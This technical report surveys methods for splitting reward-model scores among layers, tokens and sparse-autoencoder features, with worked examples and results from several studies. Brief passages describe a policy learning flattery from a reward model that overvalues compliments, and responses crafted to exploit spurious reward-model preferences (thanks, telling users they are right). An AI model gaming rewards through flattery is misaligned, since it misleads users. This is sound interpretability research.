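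Without the detached quantities, conservation fails. The final norm is one place where this happens, as the raw gradients that summed to zero in the two-layer example showed. Ali and colleagues proved that attention is another. An attention head's output is a weighted average y = Σ_i p_i x_i, and a token influences it both through its value x_i and through its weight p_i. Gradient times input counts both routes. For inputs centred on zero, they showed that the relevance below a head equals the relevance above it plus

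    2 · Cov(q, x) · ∂r/∂y

summed over output positions. The q_i are the matching scores between query and keys that the softmax turns into weights, and the covariance uses those weights as probabilities. The factor of 2 arises because each matching score is a product of a query and a key, and both receive the extra amount.

A small example shows the size of the problem. A head has a query of 1 and two positions with values 2 and 0, and each matching score is the query times the position's value. The scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 1.76. Gradient times input assigns 2.18 to the first position, 0 to the second and 0.42 to the query. These add up to 2.60, which exceeds the output by 0.84, twice the covariance of 0.42. If the weights are held fixed instead, the first position receives 1.76, and the second position and the query receive 0.

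In tests on sentiment classifiers, most of the benefit came from freezing the norm scales. Ali and colleagues started from a sentence of placeholder tokens, restored the real tokens in order of relevance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, ordinary gradient times input gave an area of 0.847. Freezing attention alone raised that to 0.855, freezing the norm scales alone to 0.907, and freezing both to 0.908. On the longer IMDB reviews, freezing attention alone lowered the area from 0.920 to 0.911.

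### Giving the attention weights a share

Achtibat and colleagues object that holding the attention weights fixed assigns no relevance to queries and keys. Their variant of LRP, AttnLRP, treats linear layers and norms as usual but changes the rule for propagating relevance wherever the network multiplies two activations.

| Step | Frozen pass | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Proportional to what each input added | Same |
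| RMSNorm | Scale held, relevance passes straight through | Same |
| MLP gate × up-projection | All to the up-projection | Half to each |
| SiLU inside the gate | Receives nothing | Passes all of its share to its input |
| Attention weight × value | All to the value | Half to each |
| Softmax | Receives nothing | Gradient times input |

The equal split takes one small change to the code. For a product a · b, the program computes half the product normally and adds the other half as a detached constant. The product's value is the same, but the gradients are half as large, so a and b each receive half the relevance.

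For the softmax, the rule is

    R(q_i) = q_i · ( R(p_i) − p_i · Σ_k R(p_k) )

In the two-position example, the head's output of 1.76 splits into 0.88 for the values and 0.88 for the attention weights. The softmax rule reduces the attention weights' share to 0.21 as it passes it back to the matching scores, where the query and the first position split it equally. The first position ends up with 0.99, the query gets 0.10, and the remaining 0.67 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the loss to a hidden bias, because a softmax returns equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. That may be reasonable, but AttnLRP's token contributions then needn't add up to the score, even in a network without ordinary biases.

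The rule's attributions also change when the same constant is added to every matching score, even though the softmax output stays the same. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged. The total passed back is still 0.21, but it now consists of 1.26 for the first position's score and −1.05 for the second's. The second token now has a negative contribution even though its value is 0.

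### The same total, split differently

Conservation fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the tokens. For example, suppose token A sets the gate input of a unit in a gated MLP block to 2, and token B sets the unit's up-projection to 3. The unit's output is SiLU(2) × 3 ≈ 1.76 × 3 = 5.28.

| Method | Token A | Token B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate held fixed | 0 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
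| Equal split | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| Up-projection held fixed, with SiLU's relevance passed to its input | 5.28 | 0 | 5.28 |
| Ordinary gradient times input | 6.54 | 5.28 | 11.83 |
| Fall in output if the token's input becomes zero | 5.28 | 5.28 | (not additive) |

The first three rows are all complete, and so is any mixture of them. We can't use Golden's tiny reconstruction error to choose between the first and the third, because a linear map that freezes the up-projection instead of the gate would reproduce the output just as exactly. Freezing the gate is a convention that treats B as the source of the content and A as a switch that lets it through, although the unit's output depends on both.

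The equal split is better justified here. Achtibat and colleagues derive it from Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each input adds across every order in which the inputs can be switched on. With both inputs starting at zero, whichever of A and B is switched on first adds nothing and the other adds 5.28, so each averages 2.64. This argument relies on zero being a sensible baseline for both inputs.

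With more than two factors, the equal split also depends on how the program groups the multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The inputs 2, 3 and 4 receive 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4). Removing any one input lowers the result by 24 in both cases. The paper confirmed the effect in small image classifiers that use attention without softmax, where two ways of ordering the same matrix products led to different attributions.

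Gated MLP units have the same ambiguity. SiLU(a) equals a · σ(a), where σ is the logistic function, so the unit above can also be written as a product of three factors, 2 × σ(2) × 3, without changing the function it computes. If each factor receives a third of the product and σ passes its share back to its input, token A gets 3.52 and token B gets 1.76.

### When the choice of where to attend gets no credit

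Freezing attention can leave out a word's effect on where a head attends. In the earlier example, with the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and the response "Canberra," a head at the last position might attend to "Canberra" when the prompt mentions Australia, adding 2.0 to the score, and otherwise attend to the opening marker, adding nothing. The frozen pass gives all 2.0 points to "Canberra" and none to "Australia" for directing the attention there, even though changing the prompt to ask about Austria would remove all 2.0 points.

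This matters more for a reward model than for many classifiers, because a good score depends on whether the response fits the prompt. If the network checks the fit by matching queries with keys, the frozen pass will tend to credit the response's words and undercount the prompt's. If it checks the fit in MLP gates, the tokens that set the gates lose out in the same way. (The attribution graphs that researchers build with transcoders also freeze attention and share the first problem.)

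A preference pair shows this limitation. Both responses follow the same prompt and information only flows forward, so the residual streams at the prompt's positions are identical in the two runs. A prompt token can contribute different amounts to the two scores only because attention weights, gates and scales differ at the later positions. The frozen pass measures how much more the word "Australia" contributed to one score than to the other, but it holds fixed the weights, gates and scales that cause the difference.

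Treating the attention weights as constants also removes the effect of word order. Llama models encode position by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, but they don't rotate the values, so position can affect the score only through the attention weights. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that AttnLRP also leaves out position, because it gives relevance to the rotated queries and keys but none to the rotations. Their extension creates a separate entry for each token's position in each layer and assigns it half of the query's relevance and half of the key's. They report better results than AttnLRP on fine-tuned classifiers and on LLaMA 3. However, their final score for each token adds only the positive parts, so the token scores no longer sum to the output and can't show that a word lowered it.

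### Which rules find the right words

Arras and colleagues compared ALTI-Logit, LRP with frozen attention, AttnLRP and two gradient methods on a task where the correct explanation is known. Six language models chose between the singular and plural forms of a verb in about 29,000 English sentences from Wikipedia. Every sentence has at least one noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Each method attributed the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms to the input words, and the subject counted as the correct explanation. The comparison used only sentences where the model chose the right form.

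The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two most relevant tokens.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP, frozen attention | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
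| Gradient size | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama, but on GPT-2 it did worse than both methods that freeze attention. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference between model families. Llama has gated MLP blocks and GPT-2 doesn't, which might favour a method that gives the gates a share of the relevance, but AttnLRP also beat frozen attention on BERT, which has no such gates. Ordinary gradient times input was close to random on GPT-2 Small, as might be expected, since it breaks conservation in every layer.

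Even the best methods spread relevance across many tokens. AttnLRP placed 39 percent of the positive relevance on the subject in Llama 3.2 1B and 36 percent in the 3B model. The signs were even less informative. LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit all did worse than random when Arras and colleagues tested whether the subject received positive relevance and all other tokens received zero or negative relevance. A positive contribution from a word is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on it.

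The same rules can be applied to a reward model without change. The difference between two verb scores is the final vector projected onto a fixed direction, the difference between two rows of the vocabulary matrix, and w_r can replace that direction. But the two tasks depend on very different evidence. A verb's number depends on one noun, whereas a response's score may depend on its length, its tone and whether it answers the question, and no parser can mark the correct words for those.

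Removing tokens tests an attribution without needing a correct answer to compare it with. Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens from the most relevant to the least, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the model's output. On LLaMA 2 7B, AttnLRP scored 2.50 for IMDB reviews and 10.93 for predicting the next word of Wikipedia text, compared with 1.72 and 7.85 for frozen attention and less than 0.2 for gradient times input. In question answering with Mixtral 8x7B, which routes each token through a few of its many MLP blocks, the token that AttnLRP ranked first was inside the answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for frozen attention. For Flan-T5-XL, which has no such routing, the figures were 94 and 91 percent.

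You et al. reached the opposite ranking by removing one input token at a time in BERT sentiment classifiers and comparing the change in output with each token's relevance. Frozen attention agreed with these changes better than AttnLRP did, mainly because of the middle and late layers. In the early layers, AttnLRP's equal split could be better. They suspect that AttnLRP's softmax rule explains its weaker agreement, because the rule relies on the slope of the softmax at the observed scores, and removing a token can change those scores substantially.

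Removing many tokens in sequence tests how well a method ranks tokens across the whole text, while removing them one at a time tests how well it estimates each token's own effect. The models also differ. For a reward model built on Llama, the results from Achtibat and colleagues and from Arras and colleagues favour AttnLRP for finding the words that matter. The frozen pass is better when the contributions have to add up to the score, for example to measure how much of it came from the prompt and how much from the response.

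Researchers have also started to use relevance to change what a model does. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, applied AttnLRP to models that answer questions about images and recordings, and found that wrong answers tended to come with low relevance on the image or sound. They then adjusted the keys and values at each step of generation to raise that relevance. On a test that asks whether an object appears in a picture, the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 79.8 to 87.9 percent. The improvement suggests that AttnLRP's total for a large group of tokens reflects something the model uses, but it doesn't confirm any single token's share.

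## What do methods that change or differentiate the input say about each token?

Replacing a token and scoring the text again captures effects that the frozen pass leaves out, such as a word's influence on where an attention head attends. These methods treat the reward model as a function of its input, so most need no rules for dividing credit inside the network. They do need a replacement for the token, and the result depends on which one is chosen.

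### Replacing a token or following the gradient

The most direct method swaps one token's embedding e_i for the embedding e_∅ of a null token and records how far the score falls:

    C_i = r(E) − r(E with e_∅ in place of e_i)

E is the full list of embeddings. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines a token's influence this way. Its null token is the padding token, which almost never appears inside a response. Replacing a token with the padding token keeps the text the same length, so the other tokens keep their positions. A response of 500 tokens needs 501 forward passes, one for the original response and one for each replaced token.

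A first-order estimate needs only one forward and one backward pass for all the tokens together:

    C_i ≈ ∇_i r(E) · (e_i − e_∅)

Here ∇_i r(E) is the gradient of the score with respect to e_i. When e_∅ is the zero vector, this is gradient times input, which Arras and colleagues found to be close to random on GPT-2 Small.

The first-order estimate uses the slope at the actual embedding, so it can be inaccurate for a change as large as replacing a word. Suppose we move the embedding of "Canberra" gradually from the null token (s = 0) to its actual value (s = 1), and the score along the way is 2 + 8s − 4s². Replacing the word with the null token lowers the score by 4 points, from 6 to 2. But the slope at s = 1 is 8 − 8 = 0, so the estimated effect is zero.

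Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along the whole path from the baseline:

    C_i = (e_i − e_∅) · ∫₀¹ ∇_i r( E_∅ + s(E − E_∅) ) ds

E_∅ is the same text with every response token replaced by the null token. In the example, the slopes at s = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are 7.2, 5.6, 4.0, 2.4 and 0.8. Their average is 4.0, which matches the true effect. The full method moves all the tokens at once, so each token's share also depends on the state of the others along the path. It requires one forward and one backward pass per point on the path, and most of those points are embeddings that don't correspond to any real token.

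### Shapley values, prefixes and attention weights

Shapley values, the averages over every order that justified AttnLRP's equal split, also work for whole tokens. Let v(S) be the score when only the tokens in S are present and null tokens fill the other places. For a response of n tokens,

    C_i = Σ_S  |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ·  [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all the sets that leave out token i. An exact calculation needs a score for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets, or more than a million for 20 tokens. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, reduce this in two ways. They treat phrases or sentences as the units when responses are long, and they compute Owen values, which arrange the units in nested groups and include or exclude other groups only as whole blocks. The number of scores then grows with the square of the number of units.

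Prefix differences compare the scores of successively longer beginnings of the response:

    C_t = r(x, y₁…y_t) − r(x, y₁…y_(t−1))

These differences sum to the score of the full response minus the score of an empty one, because every intermediate score cancels. Information only flows forward through the text, so a single pass produces a final vector at every position and could score every prefix with little extra computation. But training used the head only on the vector at the end of a complete response. Adding an end marker after each prefix gives the head the kind of position it was trained on, but the text still breaks off in the middle, so a token can gain credit just for finishing a sentence. SCAR has a similar problem, and Cao and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that the reward model can meaningfully score partial text. Process reward models are better suited to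 scoring prefixes, at least at the ends of steps, where they are trained to make predictions.

Attention weights need no extra passes at all. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take the weights with which the last position attends to each response token in the last layer, average them over heads and rescale them to add up to one:

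    C_i = α_i · r(x, y)

These shares sum to the score by construction. They all have the same sign as the score, so a harmful phrase in a good response gets positive credit, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Cao and colleagues add that the last layer does not capture what earlier layers did, and that in their example much of the credit goes to the final full stop.

| Method | Cost for n tokens | Baseline | Contributions add up to |
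|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing one token | n + 1 forward passes | Null token, rest of the text unchanged | No fixed total |
| First-order estimate | 1 forward, 1 backward | Null token | No fixed total |
| Integrated gradients, m points | m forward, m backward | Response of null tokens | Score minus baseline score |
| Shapley values | 2ⁿ forward passes, or about n² with Owen values | Response of null tokens | Score minus baseline score |
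| Prefix differences | 1 forward pass, or n + 1 with end markers | Empty response | Score minus baseline score |
| Attention weights | Nothing beyond the scoring pass | None | Score |

### One response worked by hand

Take the response "Canberra, not Sydney" to the question about Australia's capital, and treat its three words as the units. Suppose a reward model gives these scores when null tokens replace the missing words:

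| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Canberra | 5 |
| not | 1 |
| Sydney | 0 |
| Canberra, not | 5 |
| Canberra, Sydney | 2 |
| not, Sydney | 2 |
| Canberra, not, Sydney | 6 |

Replacing only "Sydney" lowers the score from 6 to 5, so its replacement effect is 1. Its Shapley value is the average of what it adds across all six orders of the tokens. It adds −1 in the two orders where it comes first, −3 in the order "Canberra", "Sydney", "not", and 1 in the other three, which gives −2/6 ≈ −0.33. The prefixes score 1, 5, 5 and 6, if we assume that cutting off the end has the same effect as filling it with null tokens.

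| Method | Canberra | not | Sydney | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing one word | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Shapley value | 3.67 | 1.67 | −0.33 | 5 |
| Prefix difference | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The three methods use the same eight scores but give the word "not" 4, 1.67 or 0 points. "Not" changes the score a lot if "Sydney" is present and not at all otherwise, and the methods differ in which of those situations they count. If we treat "not Sydney" as one unit, all three methods give 4 points to "Canberra" and 1 to the phrase.

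SCAR also sets the value of the empty set to zero instead of using the score of a blank response. In the example, this adds a third of a point to every word, and "Sydney" rises from −0.33 to 0. Training on pairs leaves the overall level of the scores for a prompt arbitrary. If every score for this prompt were 3 points higher, each word would gain another full point, and "Sydney" would end up with +1. Using the blank response's actual score keeps this arbitrary level out of the contributions.

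### Token credit for reinforcement learning

Nearly all the studies that apply these methods to reward models do so to improve the training signal for a language model, not to explain the reward model. In standard RLHF, the policy (the language model in training) receives the score only at the last token, so the learning algorithm has to estimate which earlier tokens contributed to it. Dividing the score among tokens gives the policy feedback throughout the response.

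Chan and colleagues did this with attention weights in 2024. On a task that rewarded positive film reviews, their policy averaged a reward of 8.32 during training, compared with 7.21 for the standard method. It also reached the standard method's best level in fewer than half as many steps. In single-turn dialogue, an automated judge preferred their policy's responses 69 percent of the time.

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, replaced attention weights with SHAP and LIME, two methods that score many masked copies of a text and fit a linear model to the results. SHAP weights the copies so that the fitted coefficients estimate Shapley values. A softmax turned the coefficients into positive shares. Koo and colleagues then chose the weight of each source of credit with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that picks each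 new setting based on earlier results. After 25 trials on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the policy trained on a mixture of SHAP and LIME had an average test reward of 6.58, compared with 5.94 for the policy trained on the undivided score. Adding attention weights as a third source lowered the average to 5.74. Koo and colleagues attributed the drop to running too few trials for the larger search.

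SCAR keeps the signs of the Shapley values. In one example, a sentiment classifier acts as the reward model for a film review that describes scenes as "disturbing to sit through" but ends by praising a powerful and moving story. The words in the quoted phrase get negative credit, while "powerful" gets 2.2 points and "moving" gets 4.0. Policies trained with SCAR had the highest test rewards on all three tasks that Cao and colleagues tried. On instruction following, a GPT-4 judge preferred their responses to those of the standard method 56.3 percent of the time.

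The two methods from 2026 rely on gradients. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether a response meets a criterion, such as being medically sound, and attributes the verdict to individual tokens. It multiplies the gradient of the verdict's log-probability by each token's embedding, applies a softmax to the results and divides the reward among the tokens in those proportions. The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. On ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 68.9 with the reward divided this way and 65.9 with it undivided.

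Wu and colleagues call their method P2T, for process-to-token. A process reward model gives each step of a solution a score R_s, and the first-order estimate with the padding token divides part of it among the step's tokens:

    reward_i = R_s + η · R_s · |C_i| / Σ_j |C_j|,   with η = 0.5

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. With a reward only for correct final answers, the model solved 28.8 percent of the problems from AIME24, a 2024 mathematics competition. Adding P2T raised this to 40.3 percent.

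Part of this gain comes from the process reward model. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was 48.0 percent with the outcome reward, 50.6 when every token also received its step's score, and 53.8 when the reward also depended on each token's share of the step's influence. These shares account for 3.2 of the 5.8 points gained. They adjust the reward only slightly. In a step of 100 tokens, the average token gets half a percent more than R_s, and a token with a fifth of the step's total influence gets 10 percent more.

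The choice of null token affected accuracy about as much as dividing the reward among tokens at all. Accuracy fell from 53.8 percent to 52.5 with the average embedding of the vocabulary, 51.4 with zeros, and 50.3 with the end-of-turn marker, which is slightly below the result without token shares. Wu and colleagues suggest that the end-of-turn marker is a poor substitute for missing content because it signals a finished response, which is close to what the reward model judges. The same objection applies to using it as a neutral baseline in a heatmap.

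### Why better training is weak evidence for an attribution

The formulas above suggest that an incorrect attribution can also improve training, so better training isn't good evidence that an attribution is correct. When an algorithm doesn't discount later rewards, the return of a response is the sum of its token rewards. Any split that adds up to the score therefore gives every response the same return, and the best policy stays the same. Chan et al., Cao et al. and Koo et al. each present a version of this result as a guarantee that their method is safe, but it would also hold for a method that gave the entire score to an arbitrary token.

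Splitting the score across tokens can change how quickly and reliably the policy learns, and even a split with no information in it can help. As a control, Chan and colleagues spread the score evenly over all tokens. In dialogue, this averaged a reward of 6.44 during training, compared with 5.78 for the undivided score and 6.55 for attention weights, so equal shares produced six-sevenths of the improvement that attention weights did. Cao and colleagues ran the same control with the same reward model and helpfulness data, and found that equal shares did worse than the undivided score on the test set, 6.17 to 6.93. One study measured rewards during training and the other afterwards, but we can't learn much about individual tokens from a comparison this unstable.

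P2T's result on signs is even harder to reconcile with reading the shares as explanations. The default formula ignores whether a token raised or lowered the step's score, so in a correct step, a token that lowered the score still earns a bonus. Wu and colleagues also tried a signed version, which rewards tokens that raised the score and penalises those that lowered it. Accuracy was 52.6 percent with the signed version and 53.8 percent with the default. They suspect that positive and negative amounts within a step are out of balance. The formula that worked better for training was therefore a less faithful account of the reward model. Grad2Reward and the method from Koo and colleagues also lose the signs, because a softmax makes every share positive.

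The same attribution can also improve results on one benchmark and worsen them on another. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, the policy that Koo and colleagues trained with SHAP alone had a lower win rate than the one trained on the undivided score (53.8 vs. 57.6 percent), but it scored higher on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation (7.81 vs. 7.17).

An accurate attribution may also train a worse policy in some cases. If a reward model overvalues compliments, a correct attribution gives the opening compliment a large share of the score, and the policy learns flattery faster. An attribution that wrongly credited the factual content would probably train a better policy.

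### What complete attributions can't guarantee

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near the input. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks. A method is linear if its attribution of a sum of two functions is the sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete and linear.

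The idea of the proof is that a complete method has to account for the whole distance from the baseline, while questions about behaviour usually concern a smaller region. We can fix how a function behaves close to the input and then alter it further away until the contribution takes whatever value we like. The path for "Canberra" shows the converse. All three of these functions rise from 2 at the null token to 6 at the actual word:

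| Score along the path | Contribution | Slope at the actual word |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 4s | 4 | 4 |
| 2 + 8s − 4s² | 4 | 0 |
| 2 + 12s − 8s² | 4 | −4 |

If a token's contribution is 4, moving its embedding slightly further in the same direction could therefore raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The plain gradient correctly predicts the effect of very small changes, but this is less useful for text than for images because even the closest synonym's embedding is some distance away.

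The theorem doesn't cover every method in this report. Replacing one token isn't complete, as the total of 9 in the worked example shows, and the frozen pass depends on the network's implementation as well as the function it computes. Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on tables and images, not text.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) replies that the result is unsurprising, since nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly nonlinear function. But its own theorems show that attribution to individual features can fail even for very simple functions when one group of features is correlated. It also gives positive results for attribution to groups of features. The worked example is consistent with this, since the methods agreed once "not Sydney" became a single unit. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more general defence.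 It accepts such criticisms mainly as guidance for research and objects to giving up imperfect methods in practice.

This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns what an attribution can guarantee across a whole class of models. A trained reward model is one member of that class, and contributions may track its behaviour quite well, but that needs to be tested on the model itself. Agreement between several complete methods is only weak evidence, because the usual axioms push methods towards similar attributions, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally.

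### Scoring many responses directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly which behaviour to study and then querying the model repeatedly. Two studies have done roughly this with reward models, without dividing the score.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) uses ten open reward models to score every possible one-token response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There are about 128,000 such responses for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Because each response is a single token, the effect of replacing it with another is the difference between their scores, so the full list covers every possible baseline.

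The models' scores differed more than their similar training would suggest. Of two models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma 2 ranked "LOVE" first and put slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The one built on Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" above "love" and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both also ranked terms for minority groups near the bottom. Two 8-billion-parameter models built on Llama 3.1 had very different average scores, −18.7 for the Skywork model and 16.6 for the other. If empty responses get similar scores, SCAR's rule that an empty response is worth zero would spread a large negative amount over the tokens for the Skywork model and a large positive amount for the other.

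A token's effect also depended on the prompt, which a fixed list of good and bad words would miss. Negative words scored higher when the question asked for the worst thing ever, but the ranking was not simply the reverse of the ranking for the best thing, because many tokens scored poorly on both questions and a few, including "depends", scored well on both. More common words also tended to score higher, even after Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive they were. This effect was significant in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the worst thing, five for the greatest and two for the best.

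Christian and colleagues also compared the models with human choices, using 1.8 million votes from a website where visitors pick which of two things they rank higher. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between people and models, and 0.55 between pairs of models. "Black people" ranked around 200th of more than 7,000 items for the voters and around 6,600th on average for the models. The voters were not a representative sample and they saw pictures, but neither fact easily explains such a large gap. One-word answers are unusual inputs for a reward model, so a word's score here may not carry over to its effect in a full paragraph.

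Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, had GPT-4o rewrite both complete responses in each preference pair, to make the preferred one worse and the rejected one better along each of 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and verbosity. GPT-4o first picked out the words relevant to the attribute, then concentrated its changes around them. An edited response is a counterfactual if it reverses the reward model's preference and a semifactual if it doesn't. The edited responses are ordinary text, unlike a sentence with a padding token in the middle.

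The method produced counterfactuals for both responses in 80 percent of pairs from a helpfulness dataset, 69 percent from a harmlessness dataset and 33 percent from HelpSteer2, where responses are much longer. Random edits by GPT-4o and an older editing tool did so in at most 26 percent. The method also detected a known difference in training among three small reward models, only one of which had trained on harmlessness data. GPT-4o worsened the preferred responses in the harmlessness dataset, and the attributes were ranked for each model by how often they reversed its preference. The ranking for the model trained on harmlessness data had correlations of 0.16 and 0.10 with the other two models' rankings, which had a correlation of 0.68 with each other.

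In one pair, the preferred response declined to give out private information about a phone number. Two of the models also preferred it, but edits showed that they did so for different reasons. One reversed its preference when the refusal became less appropriate, relevant or assertive, among other changes. The other, which had harmlessness training, reversed its preference only when edits changed sensitivity or informativeness. In another pair, about betting on dog fights, making the refusal disrespectful to the user raised the score from the model with harmlessness training. Jiang and colleagues found the same preference for disrespectful edits in two reward models with 8 billion parameters.

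The change in score after such an edit is a causal effect of the whole edit. A rewrite that makes a response less assertive may also make it longer or vaguer, and because it alters several words at once, we can't tell from the score change how much each word contributed.

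## Which human-readable features carry the score?

Rewriting a response to change one quality usually changes others too, and a component's or token's contribution doesn't show which quality the reward model responded to. Dividing the score among the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might show that quality. An SAE is a small network that expresses an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and describe each one in words by reading the texts that activate it most.

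### Splitting the last vector into features

An SAE's encoder turns a vector h into M activations, almost all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each activation z_i by a fixed direction d_i and adds up the results:

    z = TopK( W_enc · (h − b) )
    h = z₁ d₁ + z₂ d₂ + … + z_M d_M + b + err

TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero, b is a learned constant vector, and err is the remainder that the sum does not reproduce. Training minimizes the average squared length of err. M is usually several times the width of the residual stream.

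If the SAE reads the residual stream after the last layer, its features split the score just as components do:

    C_i = z_i · (u · d_i) / ρ(h_last)
    C₁ + … + C_M + u · b / ρ(h_last) + u · err / ρ(h_last) + b_r = r(x, y)

The projection u · d_i depends only on the weights, so we can rank all the features by it before scoring any text. A feature with a large projection still contributes nothing to a response that doesn't activate it.

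Nadaf gives a version of this formula that omits the norm and replaces the error term with an approximate equality. The library can train the SAE in 8 to 24 hours per layer on one A100 GPU, but Nadaf had not run the experiment. The experiment would test whether a few features have much larger projections than the rest, and whether those few explain most of the variation in scores.

The two-layer model used earlier had a last vector of (3, 4), a reward direction of (2, 1), a scale of 3.54 and a score of 2.83. Suppose an SAE approximates the vector as 4 times the direction (0.6, 0.8) plus 0.5 times (1, 0), with b at zero. The sum is (2.9, 3.2), so err is (0.1, 0.8). The two features contribute 2.26 and 0.28 to the score, and the error contributes 0.28. The error has 2.6 percent of the vector's squared length but supplies 10 percent of the score. SAE training weights errors in all directions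 equally, so a reconstruction can be accurate overall and still lose much of the vector's component along the reward direction.

The split also depends on the dictionary. One SAE could write the same vector as 5 times (0.6, 0.8), and that single feature would contribute the entire 2.83. Another could write it as 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), and those features would contribute 1.70 and 1.13. Both reproduce the vector perfectly, so we can't use completeness to choose between them.

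### Features in earlier layers

The formula applies directly only at the last layer. The residual stream carries a feature from layer 12 to the end, but later attention and MLP blocks also use it as input. A feature at any position except the last can affect the score only through those blocks.

Ablation measures the total effect. We subtract the feature from the stream at every position t, run the remaining layers again and record how far the score falls:

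    E_i = r(h) − r( h with z_i,t d_i subtracted at each t )
    E_i ≈ Σ_t z_i,t · ( ∇_t r · d_i )

The second line is the same first-order estimate as for tokens, where ∇_t r is the gradient of the score with respect to the stream at position t. One backward pass again estimates the contribution of every feature in the layer, while ablation needs a new run for each feature. If we replace the gradient with the coefficients from a frozen pass, the feature contributions and the terms for b, err and b_r add up to the score.

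Subtracting the feature from the original vector leaves the SAE's error in place. Some studies instead replace the vector with the SAE's reconstruction and change the feature in that. The change in score then includes the effect of removing the error, which is unrelated to the feature.

### An early study of a GPT-J preference model

An early study applied this to a preference model (another name for a reward model) built on GPT-J, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained an SAE with about 32,000 features on each of six layers, from layer 2 to layer 20. From about 155,000 pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, they took the 2,000 with the largest score gaps. They screened the features with the gradient estimate, averaging over four points on a path to improve it, and then ablated the top 300 one at a time. Ablating every feature would have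 taken about 100 times as much compute.

One feature in layer 12 was most active on the word "know" after "I don't". Removing it raised the score of one preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected response's score unchanged, because the feature wasn't active there. That increase is large for this model, whose scores for preferred and rejected responses differed by about 1.0 on average.

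Other features responded to repeated text, URLs, thanks and admissions of error. The researchers used these features to write responses that scored well for bad reasons. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about France's capital raised its score, as did telling the user that they were right and the model was wrong. The reward model scored made-up URLs below an unrelated fact about Paris.

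Ablation often did not account for the whole score difference between two responses. With the URL responses, removing the five strongest features did not close the gap. Removing four features for "Thank you. No problem!" brought the score back to that of the plain answer in only two of the versions tested. For repeated text, averaged over five questions and several paraphrases, ablation had a large effect on exact repeats, a small one on paraphrases and none on control responses, as the features' descriptions suggested. A gap remained even after the researchers removed the next few features.

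Some of the missing effect may come from features in layers without an SAE, or from reconstruction errors. In later layers, the SAEs also had features that were harder to interpret and left more variance unexplained. This is a problem for the exact split, which needs an SAE at the very end of the network. The researchers suggested that late activations in a reward model may not be sparse sums of features.

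In the discussion of the study, one commenter asked whether SAEs improve on the much simpler method of reading high-scoring responses, guessing what they have in common, and editing a response to test the guess. The commenter said AI labs already do this and find strong spurious preferences, such as one for longer answers. One of the researchers replied that features help people come up with guesses and isolate the effect being tested. For example, someone who shortens a response may also remove its final punctuation, and the features would show both changes. This is a reasonable argument, but the study did not compare the two methods.

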